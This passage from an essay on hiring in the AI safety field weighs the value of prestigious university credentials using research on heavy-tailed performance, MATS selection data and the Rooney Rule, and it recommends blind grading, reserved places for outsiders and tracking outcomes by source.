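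A small nonprofit, like any little-known firm, may need prestigious staff more than McKinsey does. A minister's aide can't easily judge a technical argument about AI risk, and may look at the writer's biography instead. The field also gets less prestige from universities than it used to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved out of academia and into AI companies and nonprofits.

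For technical research, though, the people an organization most wants to convince can often check the work. An engineer at an AI company can read a paper, rerun the experiment and see whether the method works. A consultancy's client can rarely test strategic advice this way.

Prestigious degrees among staff could also reduce trust in an organization. 80,000 Hours mentions a worry that the field has slowed political coordination by associating AI safety with liberal politics. Hiring only from Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley probably wouldn't help with legislators who distrust those universities.

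Credibility is a plausible reason to consider pedigree for a few public-facing policy jobs, where the audience sees the person's biography but can't assess their work.

### Whether similar colleagues work better together

In a team of six, one person who doesn't get along with the others can do a lot of damage, and remote staff need to trust colleagues they rarely see. A shared purpose also helps when an organization can't match industry pay. 80,000 Hours says that if it had to pick one trait shared by successful fieldbuilders (people who recruit and train others for the field), it would choose sincere dedication to AI safety.

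These are reasons to select for shared values about the work, but not to hire only from Stanford. An employer can ask candidates directly why they want the job. Remote work also weakens the airplane test, since colleagues who live in different countries seldom travel together.

Similarity among researchers may be especially harmful in work on how AI systems could fail, because people who took the same courses and read the same blogs are likely to overlook the same problems. The finding that hedge fund teams did better when their members had varied educations supports this, but only indirectly.

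Similarity helps only when people share something the job uses, such as a programming language or a standard for good evidence. A shared university is a weak substitute for either.

### If a few people produce most of the value

Some people in the field would accept all these objections and still favor elite campuses because they think a few exceptional people produce most of the value. They believe performance is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. 80,000 Hours says talent is often heavy-tailed and reports a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for many jobs. But it attributes the gap to a shortage of qualified people, who tend to get several offers. A shortage could produce such a gap even if talent followed a bell curve.

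The best-known evidence comes from *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012). The paper tested whether a bell curve or a power law better fitted each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fitted better in 186 of them. In a power law, the chance of exceeding some level of output falls slowly as the level rises. For example, if doubling the level always cuts the chance to a quarter, and one person in four exceeds 2 units, then one in 16 exceeds 4 and one in 64 exceeds 8.

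Of the groups in O'Boyle and Aguinis's study, researchers are the closest to AI safety. The study covers the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of 54 academic fields over nine and a half years. In agriculture, about 35 people would have published ten or more articles if output followed a bell curve, but 460 did. Across all the fields, the top 1% of researchers produced 10% of the articles and the top 5% produced 26%.

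That is far more unequal than a bell curve, but the other 95% of researchers still produced nearly three quarters of the articles, so the finding doesn't support the claim that a few people produce most of the output. The value of the articles could be more concentrated than their number, since one important paper may matter more than twenty minor ones.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that large departures from a bell curve often come from how researchers measure performance. They listed seven conditions for a fair measure, including covering the full range of performers, comparing similar jobs over a fixed period, and combining many behaviors. Data from measures that came closer to meeting these conditions fitted a bell curve better.

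The sample of researchers fails the first of these conditions because it includes only people who had published at least once in a top journal. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, considers this problem of looking only at the upper tail central to the reply. Men's heights, for example, follow a bell curve, but the heights of men over 190 centimeters look very skewed, because most of these men are only just over 190 and a few are much taller.

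The two sides also measure different things. Beck and colleagues measure what people do at work, while O'Boyle and Aguinis count results, which depend partly on luck and resources. An AI safety funder cares about results, but if luck causes much of the inequality in results, an employer can't select for that part of it.

Aguinis later revised the original claim. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven possible distributions in 229 samples of individual output and found that about 75% were best described by one with an exponential tail. This tail is heavier than a bell curve's but much lighter than a power law's. They think it arises when some people steadily add to their output faster than others, whereas a power law would suggest that a few people make sudden, very large leaps. They infer that a person's rate of output should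 predict their later output, but their starting level should not. If they are right, a few months of someone's recent work is better evidence of what they will produce than a university place won at seventeen.

The table shows how much the best person an employer assesses would be worth on average if performance does have a heavy tail. It uses the earlier example, in which 50 of 500 listed applicants and 100 of 10,000 applicants from elsewhere are strong. It assumes that strong people are worth 100 on average, that their value varies in the same way in both pools, and that the employer can identify the best person it assesses.

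| How value varies among strong people | Assess 500 unlisted applicants (5 strong) | Assess the 500 listed applicants (50 strong) | Assess everyone (150 strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviation 20) | 123 | 145 | 153 |
| Exponential | 228 | 450 | 559 |
| Power law (doubling the level quarters the chance) | 203 | 628 | 1,086 |

An employer that can assess only 500 people should choose listed applicants, and it gains more by doing so when the distribution of applicants' value has a heavier tail. The best listed applicant is worth 18% more than the best of 500 unlisted ones if value follows a bell curve, and three times as much if it follows a power law.

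But an employer that never looks beyond the listed pool also loses more as the tail gets heavier. With a bell curve, it loses 5% of the value it could have had, compared with 19% with an exponential tail and 42% with a power law. In every row, there is a two-in-three chance that the best person of all is in the unlisted pool. A heavy tail is therefore a reason both to start where strong people are common and to keep searching elsewhere.

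Exceptional people may be even more concentrated at famous universities than strong people are, though nobody seems to have measured this among AI safety researchers. If they are, the figures for the listed pool would be higher.

The whole argument also depends on employers recognizing exceptional people in advance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that MATS can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork. If an employer can find strong applicants but has to choose among them at random, its hire is worth 100 on average in every cell of the table. That employer would gain more from a better test or a paid trial than from a better list of schools.

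### Choosing campuses and scoring applicants

An organization that runs student groups can't visit every university, and famous campuses are often a sensible choice. At least one has produced a notable success, as MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Choosing Stanford for a new group does no direct harm to an applicant from Rutgers, who can still take an online course and apply, but giving that applicant a lower score for attending Rutgers does.

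Even the value of an outreach group depends on how many strong students it would reach who wouldn't otherwise have heard of the field, rather than on the density of strong students. Suppose a famous university has 100 strong students in relevant subjects, 70 of whom already know about AI safety, and a large state university has 90, nine of whom know about it. A group could introduce the subject to 30 strong students at the first and 81 at the second. The famous university might still be the better choice if a group there were easier to sustain or its students were more likely to join the field, but the organizers would have to check whether either was true.

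Surveys support outreach in general. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, relies on the same kind of evidence. These surveys cover people who entered the field, so they can't show how many others had the same introduction and left, or how many respondents would have entered without it.

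An organization that favors a campus in its outreach has an extra reason not to favor it when scoring applications. The reading groups, retreats and application advice have already improved those students' applications, so adding points for their university would reward the same advantage twice.

### Record the university, but hide it from graders

Applicants can enter their university in a separate field that graders don't see, and software can remove it from the résumé. The main evidence for hiding it comes from experiments in which employers, and some language models, judged applicants differently when only the credential changed. Hiding the university's name prevents this during grading, but it doesn't help people who never apply.

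Hiding the school's name loses some information about the youngest applicants, but the calculation above suggests the loss is small once they have taken a good test. Reviewers may still learn the school, because papers list their authors' affiliations and referees mention where they teach. If an employer thinks prestige matters for a job that involves meeting legislators, it can make prestige an explicit criterion for that job.

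Recording an applicant's university matters as much as hiding it, because an analysis like MATS's can't detect any effect of the university without that data.

### Reserve some places for unlisted applicants

An organization without a formal school list can still treat some applicants as outsiders, such as those with no fellowship, campus group or referee in the field. It could reserve a few work tests or interviews for them.

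Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when this kind of rule improves a shortlist. They studied the Rooney Rule, a 2002 policy that required American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In their model, everyone's potential follows the same power law, but biased graders underrate outsiders by dividing their potential by some number. If the graders' two finalists are both insiders, the rule replaces the weaker one with the highest-rated outsider.

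The rule raises the average quality of the finalists only if graders undervalue outsiders enough. With the power law used in the table and equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, their formula implies a threshold factor of about 1.85. With half as many outsiders, the threshold rises to about 2.9. In this model, a group with a smaller share of strong people behaves like a smaller group, so a reserved place is more likely to lower quality when strong outsiders are scarce and graders are only mildly biased.

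But Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of the finalists, not of the person who gets the job. An employer that interviews a weak outsider can still hire someone else. The outsider also replaces the lowest-ranked person who would otherwise have been interviewed, who was unlikely to be hired anyway. If that person had a 5% chance of being hired and the outsider has a 2% chance, reserving ten interview places for outsiders means an average of 0.3 fewer hires.

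There is little evidence from practice. At MATS, the 14 applicants who had advanced by a special route because of their coding scores did better with mentors than the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally, but the comparison is biased because the special-route applicants also had much higher main scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average main score of 2.55 for them, 0.06 for the comparison group and 2.46 for everyone in the last stage. Mentors ranked 36% of the special-route applicants and 19% of everyone in the last stage, but with only 14 people on the special route, the difference could easily be chance. Of another 118 people whom a language model had recommended for particular mentors, only 11% were successful.

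The larger study of an exploring algorithm at a Fortune 500 company is more encouraging, because unfamiliar applicants did nearly as well as the safest choices. The main benefit of reserving places is what the employer learns, so it has to record what happens to the people who get them.

### Track outcomes by source, including for people who were turned down

An employer could record each applicant's university, fellowship, referees and how they heard about the job, and later compare these with performance. Such records would also help an employer that reserves places for an undervalued group. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) models a panel that must choose a minimum number of candidates from such a group, sees how good they turn out to be, and updates its bias. The model assumes that the panel learns the true quality of its choices, which in practice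 requires someone to keep records.

The main difficulty is that the samples are small. MATS had about 60 fellows in each of three cohorts and still found no feature of their applications that was a strong predictor in all three. A nonprofit that hires four people a year will learn almost nothing from its own records, so organizations would have to pool theirs. Pooling requires staff time, a common rating scale and applicants' consent. Raters also shouldn't know which source each person came from, but colleagues usually learn where someone studied.

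Unlike banks, AI safety organizations can see some of the work that rejected applicants go on to do elsewhere, because much AI safety research is public. The MATS fellowship already tracks its alumni's publications and could do the same for applicants who narrowly missed a place. It could then compare the publications of applicants from famous and obscure universities who had the same score. None of these applicants had the fellowship's mentors or computing budget, so those couldn't explain a difference in their publications.

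If applicants from obscure universities went on to publish more good work than those from famous ones, MATS would have reason to think it had demanded too much of them, especially since they probably had less help. If they published less, the result would be harder to interpret, because the famous universities' better laboratories and supervisors could explain it. Counting publications would also leave out policy work and anything a company keeps private. But looking up a few hundred people once a year would take one person perhaps a week and provide evidence about rejected applicants that no bank or consultancy has published.
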